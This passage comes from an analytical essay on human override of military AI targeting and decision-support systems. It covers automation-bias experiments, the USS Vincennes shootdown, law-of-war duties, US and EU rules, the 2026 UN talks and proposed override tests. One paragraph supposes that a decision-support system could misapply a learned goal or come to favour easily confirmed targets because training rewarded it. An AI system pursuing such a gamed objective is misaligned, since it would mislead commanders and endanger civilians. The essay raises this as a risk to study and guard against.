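The difference between cadets and the public was statistically significant for automation bias but not for algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less likely than the public to follow a machine when it is wrong, but just as reluctant to accept its help.

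These percentages are shares of all the analysed trials. The advice was wrong in only about half of those trials, so when it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, roughly twice the percentages above. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives almost the same figures, 8.3% and 18.2%.

Doubling the other row would mean that cadets rejected right advice 89% of the time and the public 90% of the time. Those rates are strange, because people who rejected right advice that often would have had little use for any advice.

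The way the study counted rejections seems to explain this. It defined following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who correctly answered "friendly", saw the AI answer "friendly" and kept the answer would count as having rejected right advice. The number of trials supports this reading. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and saw AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520. The table covers 516, so it must include the rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The 44% rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

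The study does not report h and f from the override formula, but they can be roughly estimated for the cadets. The estimate assumes that 77% of the cadets' first answers in the easy rounds were correct, the same as during practice, and that the advice was wrong in exactly half of the 516 trials.

| | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 258 | 258 |
| First answer right | 199 | 199 |
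| First answer wrong | 59 | 59 |
| Switched to the advice | 20 | 29 |
| Ended up contradicting the advice | 179 (h = 69%) | 30 (f = 12%) |

On these figures, cadets were about six times as likely to contradict wrong advice as right advice. Their overrides would therefore lower the error rate only if the machine was wrong more than about one time in seven. If it was wrong less often than that, accepting every recommendation would produce fewer errors, unless cadets were allowed to override only to withhold force.

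The public had scored 52% in practice. The same estimate gives them an h of 34% and an f of 38%, so their overrides would have reduced the accuracy of any machine that was better than a coin toss. This estimate is less reliable than the one for cadets, because the public switched to wrong advice 143 times and to right advice only about 78 times, which suggests that their first answers were better than their practice answers.

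Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but stress that they can't prove it. Their own model gives little support to the AI explanation. It controlled for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex, and none of these made a significant difference to how often people followed wrong advice, while being a cadet still did.

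Other differences between the groups could matter. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. The cadets had volunteered through a course and earned a small bonus for taking part. There were only 20 cases of cadets following wrong advice, so the plausible range around the model's 8.3% estimate is 4% to 12%.

Cadets responded to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time when the description of its testing was favourable and 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. The young members of the public switched about 12% of the time with either description. If a military gives its operators honest test results, those who respond like the cadets will probably make some use of them.

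These findings may not hold on a warship or in a headquarters. The cadets always gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which many military displays don't require. They saw wrong advice about half the time, far more often than an operator of a usable system would. The experiment also couldn't measure the other kind of automation bias, in which people overlook something because the machine hasn't flagged it.

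There is little other behavioural evidence from officers. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They cite work by Lushenko and Sparrow, which found that some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how forces should use and oversee it. Those attitudes don't show what the respondents would do with seven seconds to decide. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, who may behave quite differently from 22-year-old students.

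Habits can also come from the organisation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis. According to CSET's summary, doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into a force, and efforts to reduce it can succeed without ruling out mishaps. The study came out in November 2024, a month before the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets.

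### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, another Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Both sides of the argument about human override cite the case. The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), for which naval engineers examined the ship's data tapes second by second.

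The airliner took off 27 minutes late for a short flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. Its radar picked up the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". The captain had known of it as a possible threat for less than four minutes when he decided to fire. Seven minutes after the radar picked it up, two missiles were heading towards it.

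By then the crew's picture of the aircraft differed from the ship's own data on nearly every point that mattered.

| What members of the crew believed | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| It was sending a military IFF code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | It sent only code 6760, in a mode that civil aircraft use |
| It was descending towards the ship | It climbed steadily, to 13,500 feet |
| It was flying at about 445 knots | It was flying at about 380 knots |
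| It had left its route and was moving into an attack position | It was inside its assigned airway, 3.4 nautical miles from the centre |

The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began with an IFF reading. The identification supervisor selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, saw a military code appear once on a separate readout, and announced a possible F-14 to the whole team. But the equipment kept querying the area around the airport as the aircraft flew away, because the operator had to move the query area by hand and did not do so for almost 90 seconds. Investigators thought the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because unusual atmospheric conditions that day carried signals much further than normal.

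Other evidence seemed to fit. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. The aircraft was flying towards the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings. A sailor checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history of the incident, attributes this partly to the darkness in the control room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

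The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The sailor who made most of them had a readout that showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they expect. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the same readout in front of him but didn't look at it. He later said he had no reason to doubt his colleagues.

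One officer jumped up and correctly called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge the call, but nobody followed it up. The captain did show some restraint. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 away.

The captain of the frigate USS Sides, eighteen miles from the cruiser, had less advanced equipment but correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat, because it was climbing and giving off no radar signals typical of a fighter. This was a sound reason for an override, but according to Cox, he did not tell the Vincennes that he took the aircraft for an airliner, because he assumed that the cruiser's Aegis radar gave it a better picture than his own.

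### Had Aegis identified an airliner?

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this output. Brookings' *In the Loop?* gives almost the opposite account, in which the computer showed an icon for an F-14 and the crew trusted it over the hard data.

The investigation contradicts both versions. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed it as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The system recorded altitude, speed, course and IFF replies, and the crew had to judge from these what the aircraft was. The large display showed the label "F-14" only because a crew member had typed it in.

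The crew therefore overlooked data but had no machine identification to override, so the override formula does not apply. The investigators thought that if the captain had relied only on the information in the system, he "might not have engaged". Critics of human judgement can fairly cite this opinion, but it is cautious, and an IFF reply in a civilian mode did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, since military aircraft can send such replies too.

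Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile, because it was unidentified, came from a military airfield, was flying straight at him and was ignoring his warnings. That argument is reasonable for the label but weaker for the descent. A steady climb would have been one of the few signs that the aircraft was not attacking, and the captain listed the reported descent among his reasons for firing.

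Equipment design also played a part. The captain's large displays could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. Investigators recommended adding altitude to those displays and making the IFF query follow the selected aircraft automatically. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes as one of four case studies for the theory that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to accidents, for example when a system's users are too far removed from its developers.

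Cox offers another explanation for the reported descent. The airliner's track number was first 4474, but the computer changed it to 4131, the number USS Sides was using, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman to land on a carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, the answer he received correctly described the Navy jet, not the airliner. The 1988 investigation recorded the change of number but did not accept it as the cause, and it left the reports of a descent unexplained. If Cox is right, the sailors were less confused than the medical specialists believed, and a small change to the software might have prevented the error.

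### The case against human override

Michael Santoro's essay for the Modern War Institute gives four reasons for distrusting last-minute overrides: people under fire are stressed, inconsistent and slow, and they struggle with novel situations. The arithmetic above strengthens this case, because each weakness lowers the share of mistakes that people catch or raises the share of right answers they reject. If a machine is wrong 1% of the time, overrides break even only when the operator is 99 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The estimate for the cadets, who were sitting safely at a screen, was about six times.

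Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes a case in which the US Navy instructs pilots not to override automation. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot's instructions in the flight manual are to stay out of the loop while closely monitoring the launch.

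The catapult example is a good argument for automating catapult launches. The physics is the same every time, nobody is trying to deceive the computer, and the Navy learns within seconds whether each launch went well. After so many launches, it can be confident that the error rate is tiny. A force that classifies vessels in wartime has few of these advantages. It may never find out whether a boat it sank was hostile, so it doesn't know the error rate e and can't be sure that its operators are making matters worse. Kahn also wants to keep people involved, and recommends training, testing and organisation that prepare them to work with the machine.

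#### Stress

The Vincennes incident is strong evidence that stress distorts judgement. The ship was heeling over at 30 knots, loose equipment was falling from the desks, and one of the guns had jammed. The crew misread numbers that were right in front of them.

Stress is a reason to give the power to override to somebody who isn't under attack. The captain of USS Sides was in less danger and assessed the same aircraft correctly. If the Navy had required a second ship's agreement before firing at an unidentified aircraft, his opinion would have reached the Vincennes. Such a rule would not work for a ship on its own, or with a missile seconds away. It also requires the second person to form an independent view, and the captain of the Sides nearly abandoned his because he had so much faith in Aegis.

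#### Inconsistency

Two officers may treat the same boat differently, and so may one officer on different days. Santoro prefers software that applies the same balance of risks every time. This consistency is an advantage when the balance is right and the classification is correct.

When the software misclassifies a boat, crews that always follow its recommendations all repeat the error. Suppose 50 ships use the same software, and each meets a fishing boat of a type that the software always labels as an attacker. The crews sink 50 boats if they all follow the recommendation, but only about 20 if each crew has an independent 60% chance of noticing the mistake. The first crew to notice can also warn the others, which may make the number much lower.

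This matters for Santoro's own proposal that operators watch for systematic failure. A classifier that mislabels one type of fishing boat may still produce a normal number of alerts. Someone has to check individual boats and find the wrong labels before anyone can see a pattern.

People are also bad at watching a system that nearly always works. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that it is unreasonable to expect a person to do nothing 99% of the time "and then leap in". The article discusses an airliner crash that killed 228 people after the crew lost track of what was happening when the autopilot handed over control. Scharre's objection applies equally to an operator with an override button and to Santoro's vigilant monitor.

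#### Novel situations

The reply to Santoro's point about novelty is that different things are novel to people and to models. An officer who has never met a whaling ship at sea may still recognise a harpoon from a book or film, whereas the classifier in the white paper had only its list of 20 naval vessels. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that a military decision support system can learn a correct goal in training and still apply it badly in a different environment. It might also learn to favour easily confirmed targets over valuable ones, if its trainers accidentally reward that.

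People have an advantage here only if they will admit they don't know. The crew of the Vincennes decided within about three minutes that an ambiguous aircraft was an F-14. A rule that lets operators cancel an attack because the situation is strange would make better use of human judgement than one that requires them to identify the target correctly.

#### Speed

The argument from speed is the hardest to answer. If a missile will hit a ship in less time than a person needs to understand the alert, the decision has to come from rules that people set in advance. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) makes the related argument that a military has largely fixed the conditions for meaningful oversight by the time it fields a system, and that operators cannot make up for brittle or opaque software.

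But many decisions in threat assessment are much slower than that. The submarine's crew had time to examine the whaling ship, and the school in Minab had been in the target database for years. In such cases the hurry comes from the number of targets commanders want to strike, and they can reduce that number. The Vincennes case falls in between. The captain had too little time to resolve every doubt about the aircraft, but checking its altitude on the nearest readout would have taken a few seconds.

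## Legal and policy grounds for an override, and how to test one

Reading an aircraft's altitude before firing at it is the kind of check expected under the law of armed conflict. The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

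### Article 57 and weapons that nobody can stop

Article 57 does not mention override buttons or ban weapons that nobody can recall. An artillery crew cannot control a shell after firing it, so all the protection has to come from checks before firing.

A human check becomes less reliable as the time between the last human decision and the strike grows. If a civilian vehicle enters a target area once every ten hours on average, the chance that one arrives during a shell's 40-second flight is about 0.1%. If a drone circles for two hours before attacking and nobody can call it off, the chance is about 18%, however careful the check before launch was. To use the drone lawfully, a commander would need an abort command, a much shorter flight or an area that civilians cannot reach.

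The article also does not specify who must know that the target is civilian. Before the strike on the school in Minab, an analyst had recorded the changes to the building, but as far as is known, the commander had not heard of them. The duty to verify partly addresses this problem because it obliges planners to look for such information, though lawyers can still argue about how hard planners have to look.

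More than 170 states have ratified the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes these rules, regards the duty to cancel as customary law, which binds every state. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an ICRC report on military decision support, says that within a state the duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out operations, so an operator cannot hand them over to software.

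Article 57 gives less protection to some of the people in the earlier cases. The protocol's detailed rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land. For fighting at sea and in the air, the article requires "all reasonable precautions", so a submarine crew that torpedoed a whaling ship would be judged mainly under the law of naval warfare. The article doesn't protect a force's own military aircraft, such as the Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriot units destroyed in 2003, so any duty to prevent such mistakes has to come from policy.

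The ICRC's observations come closest to a legal demand for an override of software that only recommends. The ICRC accepts that commanders may use such software, but says a commander who relied on a single system's output to decide that a target was military would probably fail to meet the duty to assess all available information. It also says users must be able to examine the output independently and keep "the operational capacity to disregard outputs". This interpretation is influential but does not bind states.

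The ICRC also warns about software that merges several steps. If one program identifies a vehicle, estimates civilian harm and picks the weapon, the person reviewing the output can only accept or reject the whole plan. An officer who believes the identification but doubts the harm estimate needs a way to reject only the estimate.

Lack of time can excuse a missed check, because the law requires only feasible precautions. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish time pressure that comes with the situation, as when a nuclear missile will land within 30 minutes, from pressure that commanders create. Their example of pressure created by commanders comes from +972 Magazine's disputed reports on Israeli targeting in Gaza. Anonymous sources in those reports said that superiors judged staff by the number of targets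 they produced, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name from the Lavender system.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that this practice violated the duty to take precautions. If the reports are accurate, the conclusion is right, because a commander who could have allowed more time cannot use a lack of time as an excuse. Amoroso and colleagues also argue that, since about 10% of the names were reportedly wrong, Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it was not allowed to target. But that reasoning would rule out every method of choosing targets, including careful human work, because any method used often enough is virtually certain to produce some mistakes.

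### Can a person answer for a decision they could not change?

Responsibility is a separate reason to want an override. When an attack wrongly kills civilians, a person should answer for it, because software cannot. It is unfair to blame people for something they could not change, so a force that wants to hold its operators responsible must give them the power to stop the attack. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB make the deciding officer ultimately responsible, so their argument requires that the officer have this power.

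Under this argument, only an operator who came on watch after the weapon was released and had no means of intervening is free of responsibility. A commander who releases an unstoppable drone over a busy road is still responsible for releasing it, just as a drunk driver who cannot brake in time is still to blame for having got into the car.

An override button alone does not make it fair to blame the operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to take over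 abruptly from the autopilot.

A nominal override can make this worse. Investigators have to look at the designers and commanders if a weapon has no override, but if it has one, they can ask why the operator didn't use it. The US Army board did this when it recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director, who had failed to abort a missile during its short flight.

Amoroso and colleagues describe the opposite incentive. An operator who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong takes the blame, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the AI. The Patriot cases partly support both views, since US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures.

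Penalties like these can strongly affect an operator's decision. Suppose an officer's career suffers 10 points of harm for cancelling a justified attack, but only 2 for approving a wrongful one because some of the blame falls on the software. An officer who thinks only of their career will cancel when the chance that the recommendation is wrong exceeds 10/(10 + 2), or 83%. Under the earlier assumption that attacking a civilian is nine times as bad as missing a threat, the officer should cancel at anything above 10%. Between 10% and 83%, the officer can and should cancel but has a career reason not to. Swapping the penalties would lower the officer's threshold to 17%.

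A force that accepts the responsibility argument therefore has to do more than install an override. Before blaming an operator, investigators should establish what the display showed, when evidence of the mistake appeared and how many seconds were left to act. If the operator had no time to override, the blame belongs with the people who designed the system or chose how to use it. Commanders can also promise not to punish anyone who holds fire in good faith.

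### What the rules demand

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It says a weapon's design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and the US government has called it a flexible term. Human judgment can mean deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, so the directive has no general requirement for a human in the loop.

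US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that operators have an interface they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must end the engagement or ask an operator. This safeguard works even if nobody is watching, but it would not protect a fishing boat the weapon has misidentified inside the permitted area.

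According to the legal publication Lawfare, U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 only determines which weapons need an extra review by senior officials, and does not ban any, contrary to a common belief. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks are exempt from that review, although their operators have the least time for an override. The department can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Since the 2026 defence act, the U.S. Congress has required the defence secretary to report waivers (*Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*).

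The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader, covering military AI in general, including decision support, but it is not binding. States that endorse it should be able to respond when a system shows unintended behaviour, for example by deactivating it, and should train users to reduce the risk of automation bias. Like the US principle of governability, the declaration does not expressly allow operators to reject a single wrong label from a system that is otherwise working.

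Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. For some biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army using camp-protection software to identify people near a fence would not have to meet Article 14, though a border police force using the same software might.

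Negotiators at the United Nations have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years. Their draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and would allow these weapons only if their use complies with existing law, including the duty to take precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objects that the draft does not clearly prohibit weapons that lack such control.

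It also objects that negotiators deleted a requirement that effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) likewise treats predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful control. The deletion matters because a well-founded override depends on traceability.

According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that people cannot keep the ability to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The delegation is right that nobody may be able to stop a particular shot, but a person may still be able to stop the next one. USS Gettysburg, for example, fired at its second friendly jet about a minute after the first. The text could meet the objection and keep the override by requiring control for as long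 as the weapon can respond to commands.

### The position in late 2026

The talks produced no treaty and no mandate to negotiate one. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, and any of its 128 member states could block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

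JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that an expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", which seems generous because Russia and the United States can still block a binding text, although campaigners count 98 states that support one or are open to it. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that references to human judgement create no new legal standard.

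US policy is changing faster. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and the 2023 version appears to be the latest public text.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, warned the defence secretary that a hasty revision of the 2023 directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. In his letter, Gallego (2026) credits the directive with procedures that ensure weapons work as intended and "allow for termination". He fears that an enemy could trick a poorly tested weapon into causing a disaster, to get the host country to close its bases to US forces. He also asked how the new version would guard against risks from AI targeting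 recommendations.

In April, the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

Congress may write some requirements into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the annual defence bill would require systems to have methods for intervention or termination, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive, and would leave it more discretion. The bill was still before Congress at the start of December.

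### Which rules reach decision support

Most of these texts concern weapons that select and attack targets on their own. They often don't cover software that ranks targets for a person to approve, even though that software can also contribute to deaths.

| Text | Is it binding? | Does it reach decision support? | Power to stop or override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Yes, for parties to the protocol | Yes, through the duties of the people who use it | Cancel or suspend the attack |
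| Directive 3000.09 | Within the US military | Only as part of a weapon system | Deactivate functions, end an engagement |
| Political Declaration | No | Yes | Respond to unintended behaviour |
| UN draft | No | No | Human judgement and control, suited to the context |
| Senate committee's draft | Not yet | Probably, as military AI | Intervene, terminate, take manual control |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Not for military use | Reject a single output or stop the system |

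The Pentagon would narrow the directive's gap by following CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which argues for treating the software that connects sensors to strikes as a weapon system in its own right. It is hard to decide which software should count, since a map or a weather forecast also influences where bombs fall. A workable definition might include any software that nominates targets, ranks them or recommends an attack.

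Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty on decision support, but as a fallback they want states to put the requirements into their military manuals. The fallback is more realistic after the Geneva conference, and a state can adopt it without other states' consent.

Their central requirement is that people must be able to judge whether the software's inferences are true, and to weigh and filter its advice. They also want displays that slow people down before grave decisions, clear duties along the chain of command, and training that makes users sceptical. This describes a usable override better than "appropriate levels of human judgment" does, but it still includes no measurable standard that a system could fail.

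### Turning the requirement into tests

A buyer can check most of what an override has to do with six measurements.

| Measure | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time from command to effect | Order a stop at random moments and time the result | Some commands arrive after the point of no return |
| Planted errors caught | Mix wrong recommendations with right ones | Operators approve mistakes that carry no warning |
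| Right advice rejected | Use the same exercise | Overrides do more harm than good |
| Performance under load | Raise the number of cases per hour, and repeat after a long quiet watch | Operators catch far fewer errors |
| Behaviour with lost links | Cut or delay communications without telling the crew | The weapon fires, or the display looks normal |
| Lasting effect | Look for rejected targets in later lists | The same wrong target returns |

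#### Time from command to effect

Testers should time the whole process, from the first sign of a mistake until the weapon has stopped. A test of the button alone might record a time of a fifth of a second. In the Gettysburg incident, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first warning.

The slowest responses matter more than the average. If 59 randomly timed stop orders all arrive before the point of no return, testers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such orders would arrive in time under the same conditions. If one order is late, they need 93 trials to support the same claim.

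The clock must also include the time people spend checking the software. Amoroso and colleagues argue that AI may give leaders no extra time after a warning of nuclear attack, because a false alarm would be so catastrophic that leaders would have to verify every alert. They have no measurements, but an exercise could provide some. If the software raises the alarm three minutes earlier but checking its output takes four minutes longer, leaders have one minute less to decide.

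#### Planted errors and rejected advice

By planting errors, testers can measure the two rates in the earlier override formula, which are the shares of wrong and right recommendations that operators reject. In a hypothetical exercise, 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the operators reject 30 of those (60%) and 19 of the 950 right ones (2%). They are 30 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, which is above the break-even ratio of 19 for software that is wrong 5% of the time.

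The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 18 to 49, so although this result looks like a pass, the overrides might not reduce errors at all. An exercise twice as large with the same percentages would narrow the interval to between 21 and 43, which is enough for a pass. Both intervals assume that every judgement is independent, but one officer's mistakes tend to resemble each other, so testers need many officers as well as many cases.

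If 30% of the recommendations in an exercise were wrong, operators would soon grow suspicious and catch more errors than they would with software that is nearly always right. A realistic error rate of 1% avoids this but makes the exercise longer, since it takes 5,000 recommendations to include 50 errors. Airport security handles the same problem by occasionally inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see at work. A military could similarly insert wrong recommendations during routine training, with the weapons disconnected.

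The planted errors should include confident misclassifications, outdated records and missed threats, and testers should report the results for each type separately. An average could look acceptable even if operators missed every error that came without a warning. Testers should also report cancelled attacks separately from attacks that operators ordered against the software's advice, because the second kind of override requires much stronger evidence.

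#### Load, lost links and deception

A test without time pressure is poor evidence of how a reviewer will perform with 20 seconds per target, or 180 targets an hour. Testers could repeat the exercise at 10, 60 and 180 targets an hour to find the highest rate at which the operators still pass. That rate would give commanders a limit on how many recommendations each reviewer may handle an hour. The limit would have a precedent in "tactical patience", a deliberate slowing of the pace that the ICRC notes is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

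To test how a system handles lost links, testers should cut communications before approval, after approval and during the weapon's flight, and check whether the system follows the default its designers promised. Partial failures are just as important to test. The sailors on the Gettysburg did not know that their IFF equipment had stopped working, so a good test would switch off the IFF without warning and measure how long the crew takes to notice.

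An enemy will also try to cause errors. The ICRC warns that attackers can make machine-learning systems produce wrong outputs in ways that operators often cannot detect. A separate team should therefore try to deceive the software during the exercise, and the testers should count how often the operators stop the resulting attack.

### Published guidance and its gaps

Directive 3000.09 already requires testers to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to test it again after its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. But the directive sets no minimum share of errors that operators must catch.

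In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) wrote broader guidance for a US national security commission, covering decision support as well as weapons, with sections on system performance and on how people work with AI. They describe their recommended practices as a minimum and acknowledge that there is often a gap between high-level principles and their implementation. The practices are recommendations, so an agency can field a system without following them.

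The ICRC's proposals directly address decision support. Users should be able to check an output against another source of information and have enough time to deliberate. The ICRC suggests technical standards for this but gives no figures, so a manufacturer could claim to comply after adding a second data feed and a short delay. A test team would still have to find out whether officers used either to catch mistakes.

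Better rules also require staff to run the tests. The Senate committee's draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions. In the same year, according to Liang, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request.

The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could show how often the software is wrong in real operations, which exercises cannot. It would have to include successful overrides, because when an operator rejects a wrong recommendation in time, there is no accident to investigate, and without a record the force may never learn that the software made a mistake.
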